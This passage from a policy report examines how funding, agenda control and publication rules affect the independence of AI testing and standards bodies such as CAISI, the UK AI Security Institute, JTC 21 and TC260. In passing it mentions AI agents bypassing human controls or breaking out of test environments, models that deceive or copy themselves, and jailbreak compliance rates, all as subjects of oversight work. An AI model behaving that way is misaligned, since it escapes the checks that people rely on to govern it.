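Naming a deputy as successor would keep CAISI staffed after a dismissal, but the deputy would still depend on the Commerce Department for money. A government can control a body through its budget without giving it instructions. It can renew funding only a year at a time, let a minister allocate it, attach conditions, or supply computers and access to AI models that the body couldn't get elsewhere. Staff who know this may drop an awkward project before anyone complains, and then nobody can show that there was pressure.

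### How CAISI gets its money

NIST starts planning a budget more than a year before it can spend the money. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), describes the steps. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the administration's priorities and its own. The White House budget office then does much the same. The president then sends Congress a proposal, and House and Senate committees write their own versions before the two chambers agree on one. By the time Congress sees a figure for CAISI, two offices that answer to the president have had the chance to change it.

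Congress then approves the money one year at a time, often late. It passed the fiscal 2026 budget in mid-January 2026, more than three months after the fiscal year began. This makes it hard for an office to promise a scientist three years of work.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the budget, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI and lets it spend "up to" $10 million of that through CAISI. CAISI therefore has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. However, Congress did limit the department's freedom by requiring agencies to submit spending plans and to get the committees' approval before they cut or move money from any programme that the statement lists.

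A yearly vote can protect a body as well as threaten it. For fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) asked Congress for $831.9 million on the administration's behalf, $325 million less than it had received the year before. MeriTalk quotes the administration as complaining that NIST had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda". Congress rejected the request and left the laboratories' budget almost unchanged, at $844 million compared with $857 million in 2025. NIST kept its money because Congress, which votes on its budget, is separate from the administration that runs it. A body usually lacks this protection where the minister's party controls parliament.

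### Britain spends about eight times as much

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Budget documents support this, although the ratio depends on the year and on what one counts. CAISI has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK figures come from the spending plans that the science ministry published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The dollar equivalents below assume $1.33 to the pound.

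| Body and year | Amount | Who set the figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year | Congress |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27m | The administration, in its request |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15m | House Appropriations Committee, in its May 2026 report |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66m (about $88m) | The ministry |
| UK AI Security Institute, each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m (about $80m) | The ministry, in its plans |

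Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's. That comparison adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, to CAISI's appropriation. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government computing. According to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), it was supporting the growth of what was then the AI Safety Institute. When such money runs out, a body's budget falls even though nobody has voted to cut it. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Representative Haley Stevens said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations" as well as one-off grants.

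The British institute has more money, planned further ahead, but little formal protection. It is a directorate of the ministry, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026) lists two parts of the department as "functionally independent", and the institute is not one of them. The ministry describes its four-year figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money between programmes and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". Inflation could also erode the budget. If prices rose 2 percent a year, a flat £60 million would buy in 2029/30 what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

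Britain's plan helps the institute recruit because scientists can see that the government intends to keep funding it. But the ministers who published the plan can revise it. In the United States, the money lasts only a year, but the department that receives it faces outside limits on moving it to other uses.

### Small budgets and punishing cuts

A funding cut is punitive if a government makes it because it dislikes a body's work, and the body would have kept its money if it had reached different conclusions. The administration's proposed 2026 cut to NIST came close to meeting this definition, because it pointed to the content of projects that NIST had funded.

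CAISI's allocation stayed the same when the Trump administration replaced Biden's, and the Trump administration has since asked Congress to more than double it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Biden's officials also sought an extra $47.7 million in fiscal 2025 for AI research, standards and testing, including the institute that became CAISI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. Congress is therefore at least as responsible as either president for keeping CAISI small. A pending bill would authorise $20 million a year, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

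A small budget can limit a body's independence even if nobody intended it to. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* sets a 2027 target of four published test reports on frontier models if CAISI's budget stays at its base level, which NIST puts at $11 million, and eight if it gets the proposed increase. By spring 2026, the UK institute had tested more than 30 advanced models in under three years and had more than 100 technical staff. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a body can test a model without publishing a report. Still, an office that can report on only four models a year leaves most frontier models unexamined, and whoever picks the four has a great deal of influence.

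Salaries make the problem worse. NIST wants to use the increase to create 34 posts, most of them paying about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Kratsios told legislators that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST has also had trouble spending its existing funds. It committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and planned to commit $70 million in 2026, when Congress gave it $56 million. NIST can carry research money over from one year to the next, a modest but useful safeguard that keeps it from losing funds when a budget is late or hiring is slow.

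Transformer found some evidence that the difference in size affects results. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered, and neither credits any to CAISI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the companies write these reports and CAISI may have found problems that they or the government kept private. But a developer that knows one tester has several times the staff of another has good reason to take the larger one more seriously.

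A small body also depends on the budgets of the programmes around it. The 2027 budget request would have CAISI test models for chemical and biological threats while cutting funding for NIST's biotechnology programme by 35 percent. If CAISI has no biologists to spare, it will have to borrow them from that programme, which would have less money to employ them.

### Conditions attached to money

The administration's proposed increase for CAISI consists of $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That phrase closely follows a heading in the president's 2025 AI Action Plan. Testing whether a model can help write malicious code gives fairly clear answers, but measuring its respect for American values requires somebody to decide what those values are. An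 office that relies on this $5 million would have a reason to adopt the administration's definition.

Legislators attach conditions too. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies report* (2026) offers CAISI up to $15 million, a 50% increase, but directs NIST to fund a grant programme for the security of AI chips, including ways to verify their location, from the same money. Chip security may be a sensible priority, and Congress is entitled to set it, but the committee sets no amount for the grants. If they took $5 million, CAISI would have no more for testing models than it has now.

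Funding conditions can also affect what researchers publish. Under government-wide guidance that NIST says it will follow, grant recipients may not use federal money to publish results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The administration's stated aim is to stop taxpayers paying several times for the same research. A university group testing AI models on a federal grant would therefore need official approval or other money to pay a journal's fees.

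### Computers and models

A testing body needs some things it could not afford to buy. The UK institute can use the national AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government plans to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold. An independent British laboratory would have to rent commercial machines from its own budget or apply to a public programme for time on the national ones.

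Access to unreleased models is even harder to replace. Developers have signed agreements with the British and American governments partly because governments can offer them something in return, such as classified knowledge about weapons or a good relationship with a future regulator. A private testing body would have to bargain with each company separately. Even CAISI's position is uncertain. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Without agreements or a law requiring developers to give it access, even a well-funded multi-stakeholder council could examine only models already on the market.

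### Paying civil society to write standards

The European Union funds some of the organisations that might be expected to criticise it. It gives grants to ANEC, ETUC and the two other associations with a recognised place at JTC 21 under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardisation. Annex III of the regulation requires each organisation to have a mandate from national groups in at least two thirds of the member states. Consumer and environmental organisations must also be non-profit and independent of industry. The conditions on independence mention business but not the European Commission, which awards the grants.

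The money can cover an organisation's running costs, its technical and legal expertise, and its participation in committees. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes two further schemes: StandICT.eu, which supports individual experts in need, and grants to recruit people from civil society, universities and small firms. The Commission gave no amounts for any of this support, so it is hard to judge whether it comes close to what companies spend. ANEC, the consumer association, runs largely on money from the EU and the neighbouring countries of the European Free Trade Association, with in-kind help from national consumer groups. ETUC also receives dues from its member unions, so it would manage more easily than ANEC without a grant.

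Participants funded by the Commission have opposed it in public. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, ANEC objected to the Act's reliance on standards in matters of fundamental rights, a central feature of its design. ANEC's grants continued after this. ETUC has also used its position at JTC 21 to press for a more inclusive process.

The complaint to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21 came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which relies mainly on grants from private foundations. None of the four funded associations brought it. They may have thought that quiet work inside the committee would achieve more, and they may have been right. Outsiders cannot tell whether a grant also made them more cautious.

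The Commission can also change the terms of its grants. In late 2024 it told environmental groups that they could no longer use grants from LIFE, its environment programme, to lobby EU institutions. Groups under such a rule can still criticise the Commission, but they must fund the criticism with other money, which leaves those with no other money in the weakest position.

Without the grants, consumer representatives would probably miss many of JTC 21's meetings, so ending the grants would give companies more influence. It would be better to fix the amounts for several years and have someone other than the Commission's standards officials award them.

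### Money voted in advance

An advance appropriation is money that a legislature votes one or more years before the recipient can spend it. From the mid-1970s Congress voted money two years ahead for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that passed most of its federal money to local radio and television stations. Congress did this to keep politicians from using the budget to punish programmes they disliked. If a broadcaster annoyed a president in 2023, for example, the CPB's money for 2024 and 2025 was already law.

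The arrangement lasted about 50 years, even though several presidents tried to cut the CPB's funding. It didn't stop Congress from taking back part of the advance money in the 1980s and 1990s.

In June 2025 President Trump, who accused NPR and PBS of political bias, asked Congress to cancel the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's (CPB) funding of $535 million for each of fiscal 2026 and 2027. He used a 1974 budget law that lets a president propose cancelling money Congress has already approved. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213, and Trump signed the cancellation on 24 July. A week later the CPB announced that it would close, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

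Most spending bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a minority can normally protect a programme it supports by refusing to pass a budget without it. But a rescission needs only a simple majority. Voting money in advance therefore only delayed political control, and the protection failed when a president and narrow majorities in both chambers wanted the same cut.

Advance funding would still help an AI testing office. It would protect the office from late budgets and from a single hostile budget negotiation, and opponents would need a public vote to cancel the money. But a testing center with a few dozen staff would have far fewer defenders than public broadcasting, which had local stations in every state to lobby for it.

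### A compulsory levy

A levy can fund a body without a yearly decision by the legislature. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed with accounts that their auditors had approved. The board inspects audit firms and can fine them. Most of its money comes from annual fees on brokers and on companies with publicly traded shares, which pay in proportion to their market value. Audit firms pay only minor fees, so the board does not depend on the firms it inspects. It also gains no money by fining them, because the law directs the proceeds to scholarships for accounting students.

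The SEC, however, appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and fee each year. Congress originally allowed the SEC to dismiss members only for good cause. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the first of its decisions narrowing *Humphrey's Executor*. SEC chairs of both parties have used the resulting freedom to change the board. The SEC named an entirely new board in 2017, and in 2021, under Joe Biden, it dismissed the chair and invited applications for all five seats.

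In July 2025 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to step down, and she did, although her second term ran until 2029. The SEC again sought candidates for every seat, and in January 2026 it named a new chair and three other new members. Within weeks of Williams's departure, the board had postponed by a year a major new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. Some firms had asked for more time, so the delay may have been reasonable, but a change of leadership also makes such decisions easier.

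The levy didn't protect the budget either. Companies must pay whatever budget the SEC approves, but the SEC can approve a smaller one. For 2026 it approved about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by about half.

A levy on frontier AI would also be vulnerable because a handful of developers would pay most of it. If one of them sued, moved abroad or went bankrupt, the testing body could lose a large share of its budget. The PCAOB faces less of this risk because thousands of companies share its fee. Legislators could spread the cost of an AI levy by also charging large companies that use AI, as the PCAOB charges the companies that rely on audits. A standards body that AI developers funded voluntarily would be more exposed, since a developer could stop paying.

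### Several donors

A body with several sources of money can survive losing one of them. The CPB closed when it lost its funding from Congress, which had supplied nearly all its money. NPR got about 1 percent of its budget directly from the federal government and PBS about 15 percent, and both cut costs and kept operating. The ILO also kept working after the United States stopped paying, though it cut hundreds of jobs.

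Suppose each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year. A body with one donor then has a 10 percent chance of losing all its income. A body with five equal donors who decide independently has less than a 1 percent chance of losing more than half its income, but a 41 percent chance of losing at least one donor. It will therefore face a budget shortfall of a fifth or more in about two years out of five, and its managers will spend much of their time keeping donors happy.

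Donors do not always act independently. Five AI developers might all dislike the same report, and five allied governments might all come under pressure from Washington. Mixed funding works best when donors want different things, but that is also when they are most likely to make conflicting demands.

Donors to the World Health Organization together largely determine what it can do, although no single donor controls it. Compulsory dues from member states cover less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest is voluntary, and donors usually specify what it is for, so diseases that interest donors get money more easily than others. A body that takes gifts, as the UN's scientific panel on AI does, can avoid some of this influence by putting them in a common fund and refusing any given for a specific purpose.

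### Secure money under a government's appointees

Secure funding lets a testing body hire scientists on longer contracts, maintain its equipment and finish a difficult study during a change of government. The PCAOB's inspectors kept working through three changes of leadership. Secure funding also makes staff a little bolder, because they are less likely to lose their jobs over an unpopular finding.

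Secure funding does much less to protect decisions made at the top. A minister who can replace the head of a body can change what it examines and how it words its conclusions without touching the budget. Secure funding may make the appointments more valuable to a government, because a loyal head would control a large income that the legislature could not easily withhold. A yearly funding vote can threaten a body's independence, but once the body falls under political control, that vote is one of the few ways opposition legislators can object.

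Safeguards on funding work best together with safeguards on appointments. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, has both. A commission of members of parliament reviews its budget, so the Treasury cannot set it alone. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and the prime minister can nominate a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who is by convention an opposition politician.

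CAISI is far from such an arrangement, but its funding would be safer if Congress replaced "up to" with "no less than" in its next budget. The department would then have to spend the whole sum on the center, although it could still choose who directs the spending.

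## Who sets the mandate and the agenda

A body's mandate is the written statement of what it is for and what it may do, and it limits the body's work. Agenda control is the power to choose which questions the body works on within those limits. Even a body with a guaranteed budget may have its agenda set by someone else. CAISI could receive every dollar Congress votes for it and still spend the year on questions that the Commerce Department picked.

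### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much power control of the agenda can give. Its model fits the nine-seat AI council described earlier.

Suppose the council votes on how much information about a new model a developer must give the ministry, on a scale from 0 (nothing, the present rule) to 10 (everything). Each member votes for whichever option is closer to the point they prefer. The three government members want 10, and the other six want 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The middle member wants 4, since four members want less and four want more.

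If any member can make a proposal, the council ends up at 4, because the five members who want 4 or less will vote for it over any higher figure, and the five who want 4 or more will vote for it over any lower one.

Now suppose that only the government can make a proposal, and that it makes just one, which nobody can amend. The middle member must choose between that offer and the present rule, which is four points from what he or she wants. An offer of 8 is also four points away, so the middle member will accept anything up to 8. (If the middle member might reject a tie, the government can offer 7.9.) The government proposes 8 and wins by five votes to four. It holds only a third of the seats and has no allies among the outsiders, but the result is twice what the middle member wanted.

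In general, if the present rule is *q* and the middle member wants a higher figure *m*, that member will accept offers up to 2*m* − *q*. The government's advantage therefore depends on how far the present rule is from what the middle member wants.

| Present rule | Offers the middle member accepts | Result when the government wants 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Only 4 | 4 |
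| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6, because the government proposes nothing |

Whoever sets the agenda is most powerful when members badly want to change the status quo. This is common in AI, where the status quo is often to have no rule.

A government that controls the agenda can keep a rule it likes without winning a vote. If its three members wanted 0 and the middle member of the council wanted 2, an open vote would move the rule from 0 to 2. But if the ministry kept the subject off the agenda, the rule would stay at 0 even though all six outsiders wanted to change it.

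Romer and Rosenthal tested the idea on school budgets in Oregon, where local boards proposed a budget and voters could only accept or reject it. If they rejected it, spending fell back to a level set by an old formula. Districts where that level was too low to keep the schools open tended to spend more.

The model assumes that the government knows what the middle member wants, and that a refusal is final. If the middle member actually wants 3, an offer of 8 fails and the rule stays at 0, so a cautious government would ask for less. Members who expect a better offer next month may also refuse this one.

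### The consortium's new scope

Members of the NIST AI Consortium do not vote on its agenda, so they have less power than the model's middle member. When NIST (2023) announced the consortium, it said much of the research would center on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". In its Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) dropped "Safety Institute" from the name and revised the scope so that the consortium would develop a new measurement science to "promote the development and use of AI".

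The Trump White House introduced the new wording in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that NIST convene the consortium to find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" that promote AI development. NIST repeated the phrase in its notice ten months later. A close variant then appeared in the amended agreement that existing members had to sign, in the public statement it prescribes for them. NIST can also change the consortium's activities to suit government priorities, so it and the administration decide the research plan.

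NIST has also changed the list of expertise it seeks. In 2023 the list included AI safety, trustworthy AI, AI fairness and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The October 2026 list drops all four, keeps governance and explainability, and adds security vulnerabilities. Some of this change came well before the new notice. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised agreement for members no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

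The consortium began with five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 have different subjects:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements
- a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme called ARIA
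- gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation
- the limitations of language models, including misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, to help intelligence analysts use the models with confidence
- templates for documenting datasets, models and tests
- measurement relevant to chemical and biological security

Dropping "safety" from the consortium's name changed its stated purpose more than its daily work, because several of these groups continue older work. NIST restarted the chemical and biological group from the earlier consortium and had already published outlines of draft standards on testing and documentation. ARIA dates from the Biden administration. NIST promised in May to continue "some" of the earlier work, and wrote in July that "much" of it would continue.

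NIST also controlled the timing of the consortium's work. In July it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that little had been happening. FedScoop reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. An agency can halt a group's work by not calling meetings, much as the ministry can keep a subject off the council's agenda.

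NIST said in its notice that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments, but in its announcement it said they "must" sign. By the end of July it had sent drafts to every original member with an active agreement. A member that preferred the old scope could accept the new one or give up its place, and it might reasonably stay for the contacts and information.

NIST's FAQs don't include figures for how many organisations signed or refused, so it is unclear whether any left in protest. Those that signed would find it hard to object openly, because NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the approved statement.

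The government controlled the consortium's subjects before Trump returned to office. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the workshop NIST held in November 2023 to plan the AI Safety Institute's work. One proposed working group was on "Society and Technology". Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, asked for issues such as bias and discrimination to be part of every group's work as well. Instead, the proposed group became the one on safety and security. Oduro is an advocate describing a decision she opposed, and a narrower group may have been easier to run. Still, inviting civil society groups to the workshop did not give them a say in the final list of working groups.

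The agenda can also move back towards safety. By October 2026 the consortium had a Task Group 8, on the abilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, which was not among the six groups NIST announced in May. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its members commented on federal guidance for developers whose agents bypass human controls during training or testing. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* traces this work to a workshop with more than 400 participants, which NIST held in response to the AI Action Plan. Outsiders therefore had some influence on the details of a subject the White House had already chosen.

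### Removing topics from the risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It reports that NIST held workshops, published several drafts for comment and aimed for consensus when writing the 2023 version. Under one of its categories, organisations should give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks.

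In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It chose these topics before NIST had consulted anyone about the revision. Further workshops could improve the wording, but participants would know that the three subjects were not open for discussion.

NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In March 2026, its slides for its outside advisory committee listed a revised framework among the documents it had yet to produce "to advance Administration priorities" (NIST, 2026). In August, the website that hosts NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried the old text, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The delay could reflect resistance, a shortage of staff or the difficulty of the job. Meanwhile, companies can keep using the 2023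 version.

Deleting the word "misinformation" from the framework doesn't necessarily end research on it, since the consortium's task group on language models studies the subject. But while intelligence analysts will benefit from that research, a hospital or bank that follows the revised framework may no longer be prompted to consider the problem.

The plan also affects which tests CAISI runs. According to the March slides, it names NIST in more than 25 recommendations, including one to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI has published such findings about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This is a legitimate thing to measure, and CAISI may well have measured it accurately, but the slides list no matching test of whether American models favour the US government's positions. Someone who sees only the published results would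 learn much more about the Chinese government's influence on AI than about the US government's.

### The reporting line to the White House

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI when he renamed it. The center must focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could help the foreign regulators whom CAISI is supposed to resist.

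Outsiders can at least see such conflicts in a written mandate, but not in the informal reporting line to a White House office that two former officials described in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

Reuters, citing The Information, had earlier reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

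That reason is plausible, because by then advanced models could carry out cyberattacks and the response involved intelligence, defence and civilian agencies. An office deep inside NIST may struggle to get those agencies' attention. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His concern applies to the tests CAISI will run as well as to what it will publish. An office that takes requests from the cyber director is likely to test a model's hacking ability before it tests whether the model discriminates against some job applicants.

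White House officials were already giving CAISI instructions before these reports. In June 2026, Cairncross and others told it to stop issuing public assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). In November, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). One of the two people the officials were to report to was thus replaced within weeks. If the reporting line is informal, Davies can keep, change or drop it without telling anyone.

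### The European Commission's request for standards

The European Commission sets much of JTC 21's agenda through a formal, published request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas of the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Before issuing a request, the Commission must consult the standards organisations and win the support of a committee of member states. CEN and CENELEC may refuse the request. If they accept, experts write the standards, so the Commission has more control over the topics than over the content.

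JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, letting small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowing a standard that did well in the public comment stage vote to skip the final formal vote. Pressure from the Commission's timetable thus left national delegations and civil society with fewer opportunities to change the texts. Even so, the first standard gained legal effect only about three and a half years after the request.

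Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or give too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard in the Official Journal and does not expect to within a reasonable time. It must also consult the Advisory Forum and get the approval of a committee of member states. Companies that follow a common specification get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow a cited standard. Companies that don't follow the common specification must show that their own solution is at least equivalent.

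The Commission has used a similar power elsewhere. In 2022 it adopted common specifications for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV.

The Commission's power to write its own specification affects JTC 21 even if the Commission never uses it, because it changes what happens when the committee fails to agree. Suppose the Commission wants 7 on the ten-point scale and JTC 21's middle member wants 4. If the Commission could write its own specification without extra work, delay or the risk of technical mistakes, it would accept only 7. But if those drawbacks were as bad for it as a two-point compromise, it would accept anything from 5 to 9, and JTC 21 could offer 5. The committee's bargaining power comes largely from knowing things that the Commission would find hard to learn.

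A backstop like this also discourages companies that would prefer no standard from dragging out the work, because the Commission might then adopt a specification that suits them less than a compromise would. The Commission could use the same power to override experts who have a sound objection, but the conditions in Article 41 and the vote by member states make that harder.

### China's TC260

In China, the state directs standards work more closely. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes AI safety standards. It works under China's standards agency and takes guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Many of the people who draft its standards come from technology companies, universities and state research institutes.

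The Chinese government plans which subjects AI standards will cover. In 2024, four of its departments published guidelines that called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Companies can suggest projects and debate technical details, but national standards need official approval before drafting starts.

This arrangement produced rules for generative AI quickly. China's interim regulation on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. TC260 circulated draft security requirements for comment that October and published the final version in February 2024. It lists 31 kinds of risk and sets out how providers should sample their training data and test their models' answers, using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The document was formally guidance, but providers had good reason to follow it because regulators review chatbots before public release. A full national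 standard followed in 2025.

TC260 produced a usable document about half a year after the regulation, much faster than JTC 21. The comparison somewhat favors TC260, because the February document had a lower status than a national standard, and the national standard took nearly two years. JTC 21 also has to reconcile many countries and cover AI in products from toys to medical devices. Still, a committee works faster when one government has already decided what the standard is for.

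Close direction also lets a government put its own political interests into a safety test. The first group of risks in TC260's document is content that violates "core socialist values", including material that incites people to subvert state power. A company on the committee could discuss how to detect such content, but it could hardly propose leaving it out. In the same document, TC260 urged developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. State direction therefore does not always narrow the agenda, but members cannot widen it on their own.

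The Commission's method is slower, but it lets the committee decide more of the substance, and the public can compare the finished standards with the request. NIST can change the consortium's direction faster than either, because it needs only a notice and amended agreements. This helped it add a group on agent containment within months, and it could close that group as easily.

### Rules that limit agenda control

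The most useful protection is the right to take up questions without a request. In the nine-seat council, letting any member propose an alternative moves the result from 8 to 4. It also prevents a ministry that wants no rule from keeping the subject off the agenda. Two AI bodies have a limited version of this right. The EU's Scientific Panel can send alerts to the AI Office, and the UN panel can choose its own thematic briefs.

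Under a 1983 law, the head of Britain's National Audit Office has complete discretion over which examinations to carry out. The head must consider proposals from parliament's Public Accounts Committee but does not have to follow them.

A body's right to choose its own work means little without spare staff and money. If an office can publish four model reports a year and the ministry asks for four, the office has no capacity left for its own questions. Legislators could reserve a share of the budget for work the body chooses. In this example, a quarter would pay for one report, perhaps on a domestic model that the ministry would rather not discuss.

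Developers could also abuse an open agenda. A company with ten policy staff can propose more topics and write better papers for them than a charity with one. A council could limit the number of proposals from each group, or let any group place one question a year on the agenda without a vote. The second rule would protect minorities better, because a majority of developers and officials could not block an awkward question from civil society.

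A published work plan is cheaper and easier to adopt. It would list the questions a body intends to answer, who asked for each one and when it expects to finish. If a subject disappeared, legislators and journalists could ask why. The consortium lacks this protection because NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members. A testing office would need to keep its test questions secret so developers could not train their models to pass, but it could announce that it planned to test whether models help with cyberattacks.

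A plan does not help if a minister gives private instructions that never appear in it. Governments could prevent this by requiring ministers to give a body all directions in writing and publishing each one, with a delay for security matters. Officials could still ask CAISI for urgent tests, but the public would eventually learn who had asked, and staff could ask for a written direction when a request seemed improper.

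A mandate set by law is harder for a government to change than one set by announcement. If Congress wrote CAISI's tasks into a statute, a Commerce Secretary could no longer replace them alone. But the gaps in a narrow mandate also become harder to fix. Members of the UN panel cannot take up military uses of AI because the General Assembly excluded them. A law that listed every AI risk known in 2023 might not have covered agents that break out of their test environments.

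The law should set a few broad duties, such as testing the most capable models for serious dangers to the public, and let the body choose its subjects. Ministers could publicly add questions but could not remove the body's own. The government would still influence the work through its requests, which would often be worth following because it knows of secret threats.

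## Who decides what is published

A testing office that chooses what to test still depends on whoever decides whether its results are published. CAISI cannot ban a model or fine its developer, and the EU's advisory forum cannot make the European Commission change a guideline. Their findings matter when others act on them, such as when a bank rejects a model that tested badly or a legislator asks a minister about it. Confidential findings are also useful because a developer can fix the flaws that testers report, but if it doesn't, only the government is in a position to object.

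Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made a similar case in a June letter to the White House. He wrote that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe products.

### Ways to hold back a finding

Under a clearance rule, an official reads a text before release and may demand changes, as NIST does with consortium members' opinion articles. Classification is stricter, since staff who reveal a classified finding can go to prison. Officials can also delay a report without making a formal decision, which is especially effective in AI because a report on a model can be out of date within months.

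Officials can also allow a report to be published but control its content. Governments may insist on approving the text line by line. Even without outside pressure, a committee may merge its members' disagreements into a consensus that few of them fully share.

A body can also publish results without naming the models. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Such results show that Chinese models have safety problems but give little help to a company choosing between two of them.

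### CAISI's reports before and after June 2026

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST (2025) reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

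CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 shows what an outside tester adds. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public.

That month, CAISI took down its announcement of new testing agreements on White House instructions. The June order to stop publishing assessments was meant to last while the government carried out a new executive order, which sets up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. This account comes from unnamed people in the Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted. Some officials thought Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was using the halt to try to gain more say over testing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged the administration to preserve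 the center's power. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not explain the halt in the statement the newspaper quoted.

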